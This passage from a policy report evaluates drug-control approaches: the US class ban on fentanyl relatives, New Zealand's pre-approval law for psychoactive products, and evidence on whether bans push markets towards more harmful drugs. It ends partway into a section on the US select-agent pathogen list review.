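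Critics pointed to deaths instead. Human Rights Watch (2021) published a letter noting that overdoses from synthetic opioids had risen steeply even though the class ban had been in force since 2018. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, said the order had failed to reduce deaths or trafficking in the class. The laboratory counts don't support the trafficking claim, at least up to 2020. Deaths did rise, but fentanyl caused much of the increase, and the class order did not change the law on fentanyl. In 28 states and the District of Columbia, CDC found that deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while deaths involving its chemical relatives fell.

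The Justice Department's claim that the ban probably saved lives is equally hard to test. CDC has no national count of deaths from these relatives, partly because coroners don't all test for the same drugs. If dealers replaced a new relative with ordinary fentanyl, users may have been safer or no safer, depending on how potent the relative was compared with fentanyl.

### The harmless members

A definition based on structure alone will probably include some compounds that do nothing, and perhaps some that could help people. All 15 members that HHS had evaluated by March 2021 acted like opioids and had a high potential for abuse. But those 15 came from the drugs that crime laboratories had found. Traffickers have little reason to sell a drug that has no effect, so the result is weak evidence about the thousands of members that nobody has sold. Federal scientists who later tested more of the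 class found some inactive members and at least one that appeared to block opioids.

The concern is reasonable, because some fentanyl relatives are already used as medicines. DEA had individually listed 31 fentanyl relatives that would otherwise have met the class definition. Five of them, including the surgical painkiller remifentanil, are in Schedule II because doctors use them. If remifentanil had been discovered after 2018, it would have started in Schedule I. Researchers told GAO that the class might also contain an overdose treatment like naloxone, which reverses the effects of heroin even though the two drugs have similar structures.

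The ban removes an argument that defendants could make under the Analogue Act, that the substance has no drug-like effect. Prosecutors can now rely on a drug's structure alone, and a jury never hears whether it does anything. Civil rights and defence groups warned that people could go to prison over a harmless powder. They knew of at least three prosecutions after 2018 involving benzylfentanyl, which is inactive. Benzylfentanyl was outside the class, but the cases suggest that prosecutors do not always check whether a substance is active before bringing charges. The Justice Department noted that traffickers use benzylfentanyl to make fentanyl, which can itself be a crime.

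A separate letter in Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) argued that the class ban would worsen pretrial detention, mass imprisonment and racial disparities in prisons. Very few people had been charged under the class ban at the time. The minimum sentences are a stronger basis for that complaint, since they apply to analogues whether DEA lists them individually or as a class.

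Supporters reply that the alternative, a new Analogue Act trial for each case, was worse. Prosecutors told GAO they thought it unlikely that anyone would be charged over a substance in the family that has no effect, and that they would consult DEA chemists if it happened. But they confirmed that no guidance sets out a process for such cases, so a defendant would have to rely on the prosecutor's judgment.

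Some groups wanted to keep the ban but change its terms. Right on Crime, a conservative campaign for criminal justice reform, warned that extending the order unchanged risked unjust prosecutions, while letting it lapse would lose whatever deterrence it provided. In 2019, a group of federal agencies recommended a class listing and a quick way to remove harmless members. Another bill, the SAFE Act, would have exempted the class from certain minimum sentences and allowed resentencing for people convicted over a substance that DEA later removed or moved to a lower schedule. Congress adopted neither safeguard in 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) points out, so each harmless member must go through the ordinary removal process.

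Leaving out the safeguards seems a poor choice. The ban's deterrent effect depends on manufacturers expecting any potent variant to be illegal, and letting a defendant prove that a compound is inert would not weaken that expectation.

### The same approach to nitazenes

The fentanyl definition doesn't cover opioids with a different basic structure, such as nitazenes, some of which are more potent than fentanyl. DEA's emergency order of October 2025 added seven nitazenes by name, so the agency was again listing variants in batches. Other governments had already adopted class controls. Britain's generic definition of nitazenes took effect in January 2025, and China listed the family as a class that July.

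In the United States, the STOP Nitazenes Act (H.R. 7970), which Representative Bob Latta introduced on 18 March 2026, would place the whole nitazene family in Schedule I. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill on 21 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Three Latta measures pass Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026), but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate. In the meantime, DEA could issue a temporary class order, as it did for fentanyl's relatives, but it would probably have the same difficulty making the order permanent.

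Congress has also considered a definition that would not need rewriting for each new family. A 2019 bill, the Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act, would have put in Schedule I any drug that activates the brain receptor through which morphine and fentanyl work. It would probably have covered nitazenes years before DEA listed these seven, and left out the inactive relatives of fentanyl. But a new compound's status would have depended on laboratory tests, and DEA had chosen a definition based on structure in 2018 to avoid relying on them.

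## What happened when New Zealand required approval before sale?

Since July 2013, New Zealand law has banned every new psychoactive product until its maker proves that it poses "no more than a low risk of harm". The law tried to control new drugs without naming them or describing their families. Approved products could be sold in licensed shops, but none had been approved by December 2018, so in practice the law has worked much like the blanket bans in Ireland and Britain.

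### Why temporary bans were not enough

From the early 2000s, corner shops and liquor stores in New Zealand sold "party pills" and later synthetic cannabis. Listing a drug under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1975 could take up to two years after an expert committee recommended it, according to the Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018). In 2011 Parliament added a faster route, which let the government ban the import, manufacture and sale of a compound by publishing a temporary notice while the committee assessed it.

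The government used these notices against 22 compounds between August 2011 and July 2013. By then 200 to 300 unregulated substances were on the market. At 11 a year, covering 200 of them would have taken about 18 years, even if chemists had stopped making new ones. The notices were also about to expire. The government and the opposition agreed that the system wasn't working, and Parliament passed the new law by 119 votes to one.

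| | Temporary notice | 2013 Act |
|---|---|---|
| A new drug before officials act | Lawful to sell | Illegal to sell |
| Who must produce the evidence | The government | The maker |
| If nobody produces it | The notice expires | The ban stays |
| What a decision covers | A compound | One finished product |

Requiring approval before sale removes the listing lag, because a new drug that replaces a banned one is illegal to sell from the day it appears. Harmless products now have to wait for approval instead.

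### How approval was meant to work

New Zealand's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* defines a psychoactive substance as anything that can affect the mind of a person who uses it. The Act applies only when the main purpose of making or selling something is to produce that effect. It exempts food, alcohol, tobacco, medicines, dietary supplements and drugs already controlled by the Misuse of Drugs Act 1975.

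The regulator is the Director-General of Health, advised by a committee of up to six experts in fields such as toxicology and pharmacology. The committee considers a product's potential to kill or cause dependence, the likelihood of misuse and its appeal to vulnerable people. The regulator must approve a product if it is satisfied that the risk is low, and must refuse if it can't tell. Applicants can appeal, and the regulator must publish a register of approved and refused products.

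Rychert (2017) explains in *A critical analysis of New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* that the regulator modelled its tests on those for medicines, including toxicology studies and clinical trials. The Ministry of Health expected testing to cost NZ$1 million to NZ$2 million a product, on top of a NZ$175,000 application fee. Each approval would cover one formulation, and the maker couldn't change its strength afterwards.

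Importers, manufacturers, researchers and sellers need licences. Corner shops, supermarkets, petrol stations and places that sell alcohol may not stock approved products, and nobody under 18 may buy them. Shops may advertise only inside their premises and may not claim that a product is safe. Selling an unapproved product carries up to two years in prison, and possessing one carries a fine of up to NZ$500.

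### Ten months of licensed sale

The testing rules weren't ready when the Act came into force on 18 July 2013. Parliament feared that banning every product immediately would create a black market, so the Act allowed interim approvals. A product qualified if it had been on sale for at least three months without significant reports of harm. The regulator approved 47 products, 40 of them synthetic cannabis for smoking. None had gone through the safety tests that the Act would later require.

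The number of outlets fell from an estimated 4,000 to 152 licensed shops. A University of Otago research group counted patients at Dunedin's emergency psychiatric service who had used synthetic cannabis. The NZ Herald reported 42 in the three months before the Act and 20 in the three months after. The head of the emergency department in Hawke's Bay, where three licensed shops remained, also saw a drop, according to Hawke's Bay Today.

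Neither report had a comparison group, and the Dunedin numbers are small, but a sharp cut in outlets would plausibly have this effect. However, Rychert describes a follow-up audit in which hospital cases rose again during the interim period and fell further only after it ended. Calls to the National Poisons Centre increased after the Act, but the law had just required makers to print the centre's telephone number on every packet.

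On the day the law took effect, the Ministry of Health's *Psychoactive Substances Act now law* (2013) said a product could be "immediately banned" once reports of harm were confirmed. The regulator first revoked approvals six months later, withdrawing five products in January 2014 and six more that May. Three of the 11 contained the same synthetic cannabinoid, but three other brands containing it stayed on sale because approvals covered products, not compounds.

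Official approval did not persuade people that the products were safe. In a survey of 834 people under arrest, respondents rated approved synthetic cannabis as riskier than alcohol, tobacco and many illegal drugs.

### The 2014 amendment

Having fewer shops made the trade more conspicuous. News reports showed large queues outside those that remained, and residents protested against them. Some residents had probably misunderstood the law from the start. Of the 72 private individuals who had commented on the bill, seven supported it because they thought it was a ban.

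A separate campaign against testing the products on animals held marches and gathered more than 40,000 signatures on a petition. Parliament responded to both groups on 8 May 2014 by passing an amendment under urgency. It cancelled the remaining 36 interim approvals and more than 130 shop licences, and it barred the expert committee from considering animal tests when deciding whether to approve a product.

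The committee may consider an animal trial only if it was done overseas and shows that a product is too dangerous, so animal evidence can help to defeat an application but never support one. The regulator said that without animal tests, a maker was unlikely to be able to prove that a product was low-risk.

The regulator could accept applications from November 2014, and shops could apply for licences from April 2016. By December 2018 the Ministry of Health had approved no products and received no applications to manufacture, wholesale or retail them. It had issued licences only for research and for importing substances to study. In July 2026 the Act still barred evidence from animal tests, which makes any later approval unlikely. The 47 interim approvals are the only ones the regulator is known to have granted.

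### After the shops closed

The early results of ending legal sale looked good. An annual survey of about 300 frequent drug users asked whether they had used synthetic cannabis in the past six months. Between 2013 and 2014, the share who had done so dropped most among ecstasy users, from 22% to 6%. It roughly halved among people who inject drugs, from 21% to 10%, while methamphetamine users showed a smaller fall, from 30% to 23%. New Zealand had no figures for the general population. At Rotorua Hospital, the number of cases fell but did not reach zero, according to the Rotorua Daily Post.

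An illegal market still developed. Police and customs made 206 seizures of synthetic cannabis and its ingredients in 2015 and 501 in 2017, though the total weight seized went up and down. Courts convicted seven people under the Act in 2013 and 172 in 2017, of whom 99 were Māori.

Deaths linked to synthetic cannabis rose abruptly in 2017. In July 2018 the coroner provisionally attributed 40 to 45 deaths since June 2017 to these drugs. A later pharmacology paper, *Characterisation of AMB-FUBINACA metabolism and CB1-mediated activity of its acid metabolite*, reports at least 64 deaths in Auckland between 2017 and 2019 associated with one compound, AMB-FUBINACA. Slides in PHF Science's *Perspective from the ED* (2025) show that emergency doctors in Wellington recorded a surge in cases over the same period.

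It is unclear whether the amendment caused these deaths. VICE's *At least 40 New Zealanders are dead but synthetics review weeks overdue* (2018) argued that it had driven the trade onto the black market. The timing gives this some support: the New Zealand Drug Foundation, a charity that favours treating drug use as a health issue, reports that AMB-FUBINACA reached the country only after the amendment. But the surge came three years later, and the compound was also on sale overseas. The charity's *We should have known* argued that the crisis had been developing even before the amendment.

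Even without the amendment, the interim products might not have stayed on sale for long. They would eventually have had to pass the full tests, and the regulator had already withdrawn 11 of the 47 under a much looser check. If the rest had failed, their buyers would still have had to choose between illegal products and none. The amendment might have led to deaths if it had kept a low-risk product off the market, but nobody had developed one.

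The interim period is therefore evidence about the effects of licensing shops, which seems to have reduced harm for a few months, but not about the effects of requiring makers to prove safety, because no product on sale had met that requirement. The years since 2014 are evidence about the effects of a ban.

### Why did nothing pass?

The Ministry of Health put most of the blame on the ban on animal evidence. It concluded in 2018 that the Act could not work as intended unless Parliament removed the ban or scientists developed an alternative, such as tests on human cells. The dispute over animal testing was foreseeable when Parliament was considering the original bill. Of the 114 written submissions on the bill, 24 called for a total ban on animal testing. According to official answers in Scoop's *Dunne*, the government had advice that some animal tests were necessary, but ministers said they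 would prefer to avoid them. Parliament passed the Act without settling what evidence a maker could use.

The standard might have been too hard to meet even with animal tests. The Act doesn't define "low risk", although 24 submissions had asked for a clear threshold. Clinical trials use controlled doses, while recreational users binge and mix drugs, so a product could do well in a trial and still cause harm in recreational use. Some politicians seem to have wanted a test that few would pass. A member of the governing party promised "a deliberately high bar", and another hoped the law would put sellers of synthetic drugs out of business.

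Cost was probably a smaller obstacle. Retail sales of synthetic cannabis in the interim period were an estimated NZ$140 million a year, or an average of about NZ$3.5 million for each of the 40 products. Testing and the fee would have cost a one-time total of at most about NZ$2.2 million. Retail sales aren't profit, but a popular product could have recovered that amount within a few years.

A more basic criticism is that a test designed for medicines doesn't suit drugs that people take for pleasure. A medicines regulator can accept serious side effects if the drug treats a serious disease. The New Zealand regulator had only harm to consider, and some academics doubted that trials of products with no clear benefit were ethical. Others doubted that a low-risk product would attract people who could buy something stronger illegally. The Act also left out cannabis, which many of these products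 imitated, because the 1975 Act already controlled it.

The bar on animal evidence is the best explanation for the lack of applications, given the regulator's doubts. But removing it might not have been enough to bring applications in. Makers never had a chance to apply under the original standard, because the regulator opened the full process only six months after the amendment. New Zealand also took a risk by imposing the ban in July 2013, more than a year before it finished the rules for approving products. That left untested products on sale under official approval, and the public judged the whole scheme by them.

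### Back to naming items

The 2013 Act banned everything unapproved but gave the police fewer means of enforcement than the older drug law, the 1975 Act. It has no provisions for tracking a delivery of drugs to its buyer or for protecting undercover officers. Its penalties were meant for people selling mild products outside the rules, because Parliament expected the government to list dangerous drugs under the 1975 Act. The government later listed the most harmful synthetic cannabinoids there. In August 2019 Parliament also removed any drug under a temporary order from the 2013 Act, leaving it to the 1975 Act.

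The rules on nitrous oxide had another gap. Selling the gas for people to inhale was already illegal, but police had to prove that the seller intended this use, according to RNZ's *Government cracking down on large nitrous oxide canisters as misuse continues* (2026). Sellers could say that the canisters were for whipping cream. RNZ reporters visited 16 Auckland shops, and at least half were willing to sell the canisters with almost no checks.

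In April 2026 the government announced that it would automatically class nitrous oxide canisters of more than 10 grams as psychoactive substances. Health officials had found no legitimate use for these larger canisters, according to the New Zealand Government's *Cracking down on nitrous oxide misuse* (2026). Importers of nitrous oxide in any form would also need the Director-General's approval. Standard canisters hold 8 to 9 grams, so the police would still have to prove a shop's intent in selling them.

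## Do bans push the market towards more harmful drugs?

Critics of drug bans often claim that controlling one drug moves supply to unlisted drugs that are stronger or less well understood. Some made this claim when deaths rose in New Zealand after the legal shops closed. Supporting it requires separate evidence that the listing caused a new drug to appear and that the new drug does more harm than the one it replaced.

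A ban can push the market towards more harmful drugs because sellers look for an unlisted replacement. The replacement need not be stronger, but less will usually be known about it, because few people have studied or taken it.

The "iron law of prohibition" is an older argument that prohibition favours potent drugs in general. Smugglers risk losing each parcel they send, so they prefer drugs with the most doses for their weight. Broadhurst (2020) notes that traffickers need to get only small quantities of the new synthetic drugs past customs. A drug ten times as potent as fentanyl provides the same number of doses at a tenth of the weight.

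Smaller parcels are an advantage for sellers of listed drugs too. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* gives the replacement of heroin by fentanyl in British Columbia as a prime example, and Canada already controlled both drugs. Broadening the list can therefore remove the advantage of selling an unlisted compound, but sellers would still benefit from smaller parcels.

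### Mephedrone after 2010

British users could legally buy the stimulant mephedrone online until 16 April 2010, when the government put it in Class B, the middle of three classes. Use among people aged 16 to 24 fell from 4.4% in 2010/11 to 0.5% in 2017, according to *An observational study on the sub-acute effects of mephedrone*. Online retailers kept selling similar compounds under new brand names, as *New non-randomised model to assess the prevalence of discriminating behaviour* describes.

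The best test of what happened next uses toxicology results from deaths. In *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026) used coroners' voluntary reports to count the drugs found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2007 and 2022. They compared the counts with the dates of British, Chinese and UN controls. They did no formal statistical tests because the controls came too close together.

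| Deaths in which laboratories found | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mephedrone | 0 | 7 | 46 | 25 | 30 | 34 | 7 | 2 |
| PMA, an older stimulant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MDMA (ecstasy) | 40 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 45 | 59 | 64 | 31 |
| Cocaine | 422 | 341 | 232 | 236 | 335 | 502 | 597 | 1,779 |

One death can appear in several rows, and the drug did not necessarily cause it. Mephedrone deaths nearly halved in the year after the ban, then rose slowly until 2015. They dropped sharply only after China controlled the drug in October 2015 and Britain banned the supply of most psychoactive substances in May 2016. *Mephedrone and Its Metabolites* cites toxicology reports from London and south-east England in which men who have sex with men made up 68% of mephedrone-related deaths in 2015.

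The rise in PMA deaths, from one in 2010 to 33 in 2013, cannot be explained by sellers switching to a more harmful drug to avoid a ban. PMA had been under international control since 1986, so switching to it gave them no legal protection. A shortage of MDMA is one possible explanation.

Cocaine is a more serious candidate. Rock and colleagues suggest that the 2016 ban sent stimulant users back to cocaine, which may be more lethal than some of the drugs it replaced, but their figures make this shift doubtful. Cocaine deaths grew by about 21% a year from 2011 to 2015, before the ban, and about 20% a year from 2015 to 2022. If the ban had moved many users to cocaine, the growth should have sped up.

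Changes in the cocaine and MDMA supply fit the figures better. Both drugs were scarce and of poor quality when mephedrone took off in 2009 and 2010, and cocaine later became cheaper and purer. In *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland*, Deen, Claridge and colleagues (2021) acknowledge those changes but think the 2016 ban may also have contributed. They cite earlier research that people took mephedrone in addition to cocaine and ecstasy, which would make it less likely that a ban sent them back to those drugs. The evidence that banning mephedrone pushed the market towards more harmful drugs is weak.

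### Synthetic cannabinoids

Synthetic cannabinoids give much clearer evidence of replacement. In 2010, 76% of the 2,423 herbal products that American laboratories reported to DEA contained the compound JWH-018, according to *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles*. DEA listed it and four other common compounds in March 2011. AM-2201 and then XLR-11, the drugs in the Zencense trial, replaced JWH-018.

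Rock and colleagues' data show later waves in Britain, year by year:

| Detections in deaths | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5F-ADB (China listed it in 2018) | 8 | 37 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA (2021) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA (2021) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA (2021) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
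| All synthetic cannabinoids | 19 | 69 | 87 | 63 | 89 | 112 | 14 |

The last row adds up detections, and one death can involve several compounds, so the 14 detections in 2022 came from 12 deaths. Selling any of these compounds in Britain was illegal from May 2016 at the latest, so British law gave manufacturers no reason to switch from one to another. The changes follow Chinese and international controls more closely. After China listed 5F-ADB in 2018, deaths involving it fell by 90%, but total detections passed their 2018 level within two years. In 2021 China controlled whole families of synthetic cannabinoids, and total detections in Britain fell by 88% the following year.

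The 2022 figure is the best evidence in this market that a control can reduce harm without new drugs immediately replacing the banned ones. It covers only one year, though, and three of the 14 findings that year were of substances outside the Chinese definition. Rock and colleagues point out that laboratories must already have been testing for any drug that later disappeared, but laboratories might not yet have been testing for its replacement.

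It is harder to show that each wave of drugs was more harmful than the last. *New Psychoactive Substances Intoxications and Fatalities during the COVID-19 Epidemic* describes MDMB-4en-PINACA as three times as potent as JWH-018, and reports that seizures rose in 2020 after two similar compounds came under international control. But the drug had been on the market since 2017, and laboratories found it in 11 British deaths in 2019.

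Harm in the United States also came in surges. *Increase in Reported Adverse Health Effects Related to Synthetic Cannabinoid Use* (Law, Schier and colleagues, 2015) found that monthly calls to poison centres about these drugs rose from 349 in January 2015 to 1,501 in April, and noted that manufacturers often changed their formulas to avoid regulation. Without knowing how many people used each formula, nobody can tell whether the surge came from a more dangerous drug or from more users.

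### From finished fentanyl to its ingredients

After China controlled fentanyl drugs as a class in May 2019, traffickers replaced direct shipments of finished fentanyl with fentanyl made in Mexico from imported ingredients. Canadian customs seizures of fentanyl sent directly from China also fell, from more than 116 kilograms in 2017 to less than 200 grams in 2019, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. American users therefore got the same drug by a different route. This is good evidence that traffickers adapt to a ban, but not that they move to a stronger drug.

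The control may have saved lives before supply recovered. In *Stopping the flow*, Noland, Contreras and Rengifo-Keller (2025) estimated fentanyl's street price, adjusting for differences between purchases, and then the relationship between price and overdoses. They concluded that the Chinese measure temporarily raised American prices and cut fentanyl deaths by roughly a quarter over three to five months. The estimate is reliable only if China's action, and not something else that spring, caused the price change.

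Miller (2019) studied how earlier events affected fentanyl prices on darknet markets, websites that hide their users' identities and sell mostly illegal goods. He checked whether prices changed suddenly at the date of each event, assuming that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. He found a statistically significant price rise around a regulatory action in China, but little lasting effect from American legal action against the markets.

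Chicago Policy Review's *Fentanyl’s Rise on Darknet Markets (and How to Stop It)* reports an estimate that prices jumped by 32% after an international operation closed three of the five largest darknet markets in November 2014, then returned to their previous level within two months. *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, which followed 12 markets during 2019, found evidence of both deterrence and displacement after closures.

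Miller also found that fentanyl cost about 90% less than heroin, even after prices rose. If heroin cost $100, the same amount of fentanyl would cost about $10, or only about $13 after a 32% increase. Cheap production is thus a strong rival explanation for fentanyl's spread, and would apply even if regulators had listed nothing.

A shortage of other opioids may also have helped fentanyl spread. *The opioid mortality epidemic in North America* argues that illicit fentanyl emerged from about 2012 largely because tighter rules had cut the supply of prescription painkillers to non-medical users, and heroin couldn't make up the difference. If so, the rules had an effect like that of a ban, moving people from a medicine of known strength to a stronger illicit drug. But they limited prescribing rather than adding a drug to the list, and fentanyl was already listed.

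### The fall in American deaths after 2023

American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third, to about 50,000. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the fall to a shortage of the drug, based on American and Canadian government data and discussions on Reddit. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* identifies restrictions on fentanyl's ingredients as a key factor.

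Inter-American Dialogue (2026) reports that deaths also fell in Canada. Domestic groups make most of Canada's fentanyl, so American action on the Mexican border should have had no effect there. The fall in both countries points to a shared cause, such as the supply of ingredients from China.

The comparison doesn't show what caused the shortage. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies drug policy at the Brookings Institution, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that relations between Washington and Beijing were still tense when deaths began to fall, and that China would have wanted to publicise any crackdown. The Chinese embassy later said that China shut down 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025, but deaths had started falling by mid-2023.

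The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that a shortage may have contributed but gives more weight to safer patterns of drug use and wider access to the overdose treatment naloxone. Both explanations could be true. If ingredient controls did cause much of the fall, they are the biggest known counterexample to the claim that controls make drug markets more harmful. No successor drug has yet killed people on a similar scale.

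### Nitazenes

Nitazenes are the replacement drugs that commentators most often blame on the fentanyl controls. *A case of fatal intoxication with the novel synthetic opioid N-pyrrolidino protonitazene* dates their return to 2019, after the United States and China had controlled chemical relatives of fentanyl. Manufacturers who could no longer legally export those drugs had a reason to look for a different family of opioids, and the pharmaceutical company CIBA had already described several nitazenes in print in the 1950s.

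The timing only partly supports the idea that class controls pushed the market towards nitazenes. *Nitazenes* describes ten deaths in Moscow in 1998 and a man who made his own supply in Utah in 2003, so illicit chemists had turned to these drugs long before any class control. The first nitazene to spread widely appeared in Europe, Canada and the United States in 2019, the year China introduced its class control. Growth came later. *Insights About Nitazene Use From Self-reported Experiences on Reddit* counted an average of 197 mentions a month in 2019–2021 and 584 in 2022–2024. This growth could still be a delayed effect of the controls, but other things could also have influenced it over those years.

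The Taliban banned opium growing in Afghanistan in 2022. Rock and colleagues cite reduced Afghan heroin supply, alongside the fentanyl controls, as a possible cause of nitazenes' widespread arrival in Britain in 2023. The Afghan ban can't explain why nitazenes appeared in 2019, and it doesn't fit the United States well, since American heroin has come mainly from Mexico and Colombia (*A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*). *Naloxone Use in Novel Potent Opioid and Fentanyl Overdoses* calls the exact motive for making nitazenes unclear and suggests that controls on ingredients may have encouraged manufacturers to use different ones.

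Replacement within the nitazene family is easier to see. China listed isotonitazene in 2021, and in Rock and colleagues' data, deaths involving it fell from 17 that year to two in 2022, while findings of other nitazenes rose from nine to 16. The total fell from 26 to 18, so the replacement was incomplete, although these numbers are small and the larger wave came in 2023.

Britain fared better with an earlier opioid, carfentanil, an extremely potent relative of fentanyl. Laboratories found it in 51 deaths in 2017 and in none over the next five years. China controlled it in 2017, but Britain had done so years before. The deaths could also have come from a single supplier, whose arrest might have had the same effect.

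### Orphines after the nitazene controls

Orphines are another family of opioids that researchers studied in the 1960s. Brorphine, the first to reach the illicit market, appeared in 2019 and came under international control in 2022. UNODC reports that 14 countries have since identified 11 relatives of brorphine, nine of them in 2024 and 2025. The most common is cychlorphine.

China's class control on nitazenes took effect in July 2025. EUDA's *Cychlorphine* (2026) gives unusually detailed dates for what happened on either side of it:

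| | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| First known presence in Europe | June 2024 | |
| Deaths with confirmed exposure | 1 (August 2024) | 30 (August 2025 to March 2026) |
| Used syringes in Latvia containing the drug | 10 of 181 (late 2024) | 111 of 200 (late 2025) |

Cychlorphine was therefore on sale in Europe at least a year before the control, so the control cannot have prompted its invention. It may still have made a rare drug common. EUDA says only that the growth in orphines "may partly reflect" the Chinese measure, which appears to have made nitazenes scarcer. UNODC (2026) and the Colombo Plan's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026) draw a similar link, but like EUDA they rely mainly on the timing.

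Better detection could account for some of the increase. In March 2025 EUDA placed cychlorphine under intensive monitoring, which required member states to report cases faster, and some laboratories still do not routinely test for it. Better detection is less likely to explain the rise from 6% to 56% in the Latvian syringes, because the laboratory was already finding the drug in 2024. That rise is also far too large to be chance. But the syringes come from one country's injecting drug users, and the share containing the drug doesn't show whether overdoses increased overall.

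The United States had a similar rise. Laboratories found cychlorphine in one drug sample in 2024 and 106 in 2025, and by the end of April 2026 officials had linked it to at least 55 deaths, 41 of them in Tennessee (HealthDay's *New Opioid Up To 10 Times Stronger Than Fentanyl Spreading Across US* (2026)). By December, *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026) put the number of deaths in the United States and Europe in the hundreds.

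Cychlorphine clearly meets the "less understood" half of the claim. *Cychlorphine* (Kusko and Aldy, 2026) describes a patient who denied taking opioids and whose hospital urine screen was negative for them. Emergency crews had given the patient naloxone, and a specialist laboratory later found cychlorphine. Test strips for fentanyl and nitazenes don't detect it either, so users can't easily check what they have bought.

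It is less certain whether the replacement drug is stronger than what it replaced. The White House drug office says it may be up to ten times as potent as fentanyl, while Kusko and Aldy say only that it is thought to be at least as potent and that reliable data are limited. Some nitazenes are also stronger than fentanyl, so someone who switched from one of those may face no greater risk per dose. Some warnings suggested that naloxone might not work, but an editorial reported by HealthDay found no published clinical evidence for this.

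Bans do give sellers a legal incentive to switch drugs. Some market cychlorphine under its own name as a legal substitute for controlled opioids, and in May 2026 it was unrestricted in 16 of the 27 EU member states. But commentators attribute the rise of orphines to different controls. EUDA points to the nitazene ban, The Week's *Orphines* cites crackdowns on fentanyl, and CFSRE's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026) suggests that listing brorphine accelerated the search for variants, which appeared about four years later. With so many controls to choose from, almost any new opioid would appear after one of them, so timing alone is weak evidence that a ban was the cause. The evidence that the nitazene ban boosted orphines is moderately strong, but there is still no evidence that it raised total deaths.

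### What a good test would need

Testing the effect of a control requires a comparison with drugs it did not affect. Online markets allow this because they sell many drugs at once. *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids* (Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2018) followed 31 of these markets from October 2013 to July 2016, before and after DEA's 2014 decision to tighten control of medicines containing the opioid hydrocodone. It compared sales of prescription opioids with sales of other prescription drugs, such as sedatives and steroids. If only opioid sales changed, that would point to the decision as the cause, whereas a change across all of these drugs would point to a general growth in online buying.

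Comparing countries is harder when they share a supplier. If EUDA compared the 11 EU member states that controlled cychlorphine with the 16 that did not, it would learn whether national listing reduces local sales, but not whether China's ban on nitazenes had created the supply of cychlorphine, because that ban affected all 27.

Studies of a ban should measure total harm among people who use that type of drug, because deaths from the listed drug will almost certainly fall if sellers stop making it. For opioids, that means counting all opioid deaths and, ideally, estimating the number of users. Emergency visits would give an earlier signal than deaths. New York City's health department used them in 2015 to track the effect of its measures against synthetic cannabinoids in near real time (Nolan, Ehntholt and colleagues, 2019, *Novel use of syndromic surveillance*).

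Researchers should also say in advance which control they expect to have an effect and how soon, so that they can't pick a convenient ban afterwards. And they need to check whether a drug is newly in use or only newly detected. Laboratories could do that for orphines by retesting stored blood from overdose deaths before July 2025. If they found almost no cychlorphine, the jump in deaths after the nitazene ban would be hard to attribute to better detection.

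## Does a two-year review keep the US pathogen list current?

US law requires the health and agriculture departments to review the list of dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, at least every two years. The latest review took four years and ten months from its public opening to the date its changes took effect. Regular review should suit this list better than the drug schedules, since viruses do not change to avoid being listed. The review did remove entries that no longer needed to be there, but the legal deadline had little effect on how long it took.

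### The duty and who carries it out

The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 requires each department to review and republish its part of the list. CDC does this for HHS, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) does it for the Department of Agriculture. HHS alone regulates agents that threaten only people, and APHIS alone regulates those that threaten only animals or plants. They share responsibility for "overlap" agents, such as the anthrax bacterium and Nipah virus, which threaten both people and livestock. APHIS can keep an overlap agent on its list even if HHS drops it.

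CDC breaks the broad statutory criteria into a longer checklist that includes the fatality rate, lasting effects on survivors, existing immunity and the burden on hospitals. APHIS also considers the effect on trade in animal and plant products. Only the Department of Agriculture must consider harm to research, a duty that dates from the 2018 Farm Bill, according to APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024). Committees of government experts advise both departments.

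The review also covers Tier 1, a subset of the list for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or serious damage to the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Laboratories that hold these agents need tighter security and an occupational health programme for staff. An executive order signed on 2 July 2010 required HHS to designate the group. *HHS Seeks Comments on Bioterror Select Agents List* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2010) reported that HHS asked for public comment later that month on dividing the list into tiers.

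### The review of 2020 to 2025

CDC and APHIS opened the latest review on 17 March 2020 with advance notices, which agencies use to request comments before they propose a rule. The dates in CDC's final rule show how long each step took.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the notices to the first meeting of CDC's advisory committee | 17 March to 12 June 2020 | 87 |
| The committee meets seven times | 12 June to 11 December 2020 | 182 |
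| The departments prepare a proposal | 11 December 2020 to 30 January 2024 | 1,145 |
| The public comments on the proposal | 30 January to 1 April 2024 | 62 |
| The departments prepare final rules | 1 April to 17 December 2024 | 260 |
| Waiting period before the changes take effect | 17 December 2024 to 16 January 2025 | 30 |

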